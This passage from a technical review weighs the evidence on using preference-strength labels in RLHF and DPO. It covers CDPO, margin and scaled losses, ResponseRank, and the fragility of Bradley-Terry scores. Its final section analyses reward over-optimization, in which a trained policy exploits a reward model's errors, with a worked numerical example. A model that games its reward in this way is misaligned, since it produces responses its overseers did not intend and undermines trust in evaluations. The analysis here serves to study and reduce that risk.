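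Annotators could also exaggerate how strongly they prefer a response. In the example, the majority could get its way by reporting a strength just above 2 instead of 1, which it couldn't do in a simple vote between two options. The payments in Whitfill and Slocum's study were hypothetical, so overstating them cost annotators nothing. Whitfill and Slocum suggest future work on a fixed budget, where a high bid on one prompt would leave less for the others. Paid annotators judging strangers' prompts have little motive to exaggerate, but users rating a product they rely on might have one. Zhao and colleagues call the design and calibration of strength signals an open question.

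### Policies trained with and without strength

In three experiments, Whitfill and Slocum compared DPO with CDPO, their version that uses preference strength. CDPO uses a squared-error loss to train the policy so that its score gap for each pair matches the stated payment.

In the first, annotators compared two policies that differed on only three prompts, so they could judge each policy as a whole. An optimizer then chose a mixture of the two policies using either choices or payments. In 90% of 401 cases, the optimizer using payments gave more weight to the policy the annotator preferred, compared with 83% using choices. This is good evidence that people's stated preference strengths match their overall judgements, though the training adjusted only the mixture weight.

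In the second, an existing reward model both labeled the training data for Mistral-7B and judged the results. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Unlike human labels, these strength labels had no noise and were in the same units as the evaluation scores.

The third used about 25,000 human judgements from five annotators:

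| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response produced | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Strength labels should produce this pattern of no more wins overall but more on the pairs that matter. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the difference in the last row is only about one and a half standard errors. All three experiments changed the loss along with the label. Training with squared error and the same target for every pair would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the label.

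The DPO runs in *HelpSteer2-Preference* come closer to changing only the loss. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same preferences with plain, margin and scaled losses, choosing the learning rate and penalty separately for each. They also used their best reward model to train policies with reinforcement learning, using PPO and REINFORCE. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an AI judge to compare responses with those of a fixed model.

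| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, plain loss | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO, margin loss | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| DPO, plain loss, preferences derived from ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

The three losses differ by at most 0.7 points on AlpacaEval, where each score has a standard error of about 1.7, and by at most 0.3 on Arena-Hard, where the 95% intervals extend nearly 3 points either way. Wang and colleagues still take the scaled loss's results as a sign that modelling preference strength matters. The source of the labels made a larger difference. Direct comparisons beat preferences derived from separate ratings by 7.8 points on AlpacaEval, though the two sets of pairs probably weren't identical, because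 equal ratings give no winner.

REINFORCE's score of 85.0 is weak evidence about the effect of strength labels, because its reward model combined helpfulness ratings, the scaled loss and an extrapolation of the weights. The researchers also didn't train a policy with a plain-loss reward model for comparison. PPO used the same reward model and scored 58.6, so the choice of algorithm and its settings mattered far more than any difference between the three DPO losses.

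### Evidence from control tasks and other methods

*ResponseRank* includes a reinforcement learning test on three simulated robot tasks and a highway-merging task. The researchers labelled 5,000 pairs of short clips using the true reward, with exact differences in return as the strength signal. They trained one reward model with the plain loss and one with the ranking method, then trained policies on each. The table gives the final return over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

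| Task | Plain Bradley-Terry | *ResponseRank* |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Swimmer | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
| Walker2d | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |
| Highway merging | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

Most of the intervals overlap, and the researchers call the experiments small. When they added noise to the rewards, the method stayed ahead on merging at every noise level but fell behind on Walker2d at the two highest levels. The merging result is the most interesting because the two reward models there were about equally accurate, at 84.3% and 84.5%, so any real improvement probably comes from the size of the gaps between rewards.

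In the policy-level results described earlier, ties and margins adjusted for noise and length gave the clearest gains. Longer rankings and fixed margins had inconsistent or small effects.

Several comparisons measured only reward model accuracy. These include Meta's test of two margin sizes, the margin and scaled reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the learned thresholds of Afsharrad and colleagues, and all of the language experiments in *ResponseRank*. A gain of one or two points on RewardBench in those studies doesn't establish that a policy would improve.

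### Wide gaps, fragile scores and over-optimization

Xu and Kankanhalli show that near-certain preferences make other predictions sensitive to small changes. This happens because Bradley-Terry score gaps add. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time, so both score 4.6 above B. If A's win rate rises to 99.9%, its lead over B grows to 6.9, and the predicted probability that A beats C jumps from 50% to 91%. At β = 1, the policy's odds of producing A instead of C rise tenfold. If A and C each beat B only 60% of the time, the same 0.9-point increase would move the prediction by about one point. Losses that widen score gaps push more pairs into the sensitive range.

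Wide gaps can also worsen over-optimization, in which a policy learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Suppose that before training, a policy produces one kind of bad response 1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2 points above everything else. At β = 1, the ideal policy would produce it 7% of the time. If the reward model's gaps were three times as wide, it would do so 80% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling would pick the bad response 15% of the time in both cases, because that is how often it appears at least once among 16 samples.

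Best-of-n experiments are therefore a poor test of whether margins cause this problem. Qin and colleagues used best-of-n instead of PPO, partly because PPO can be unstable. With one policy, win rates peaked at 64 samples for their smallest reward model and at 8 for their largest, then levelled off or dipped slightly. They don't specify the baseline for these win rates, so the margin's contribution is unclear.

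Other evidence is indirect. The split in Llama 2's score distribution and the overrated videos in *SoliReward* both suggest a risk, but neither separates the effect of wide score gaps from the effect of wrong ones. A cleaner experiment would be to stretch one reward model's score gaps unevenly without changing the order of any responses, then train a policy on each version of the reward model, with β tuned separately for each.
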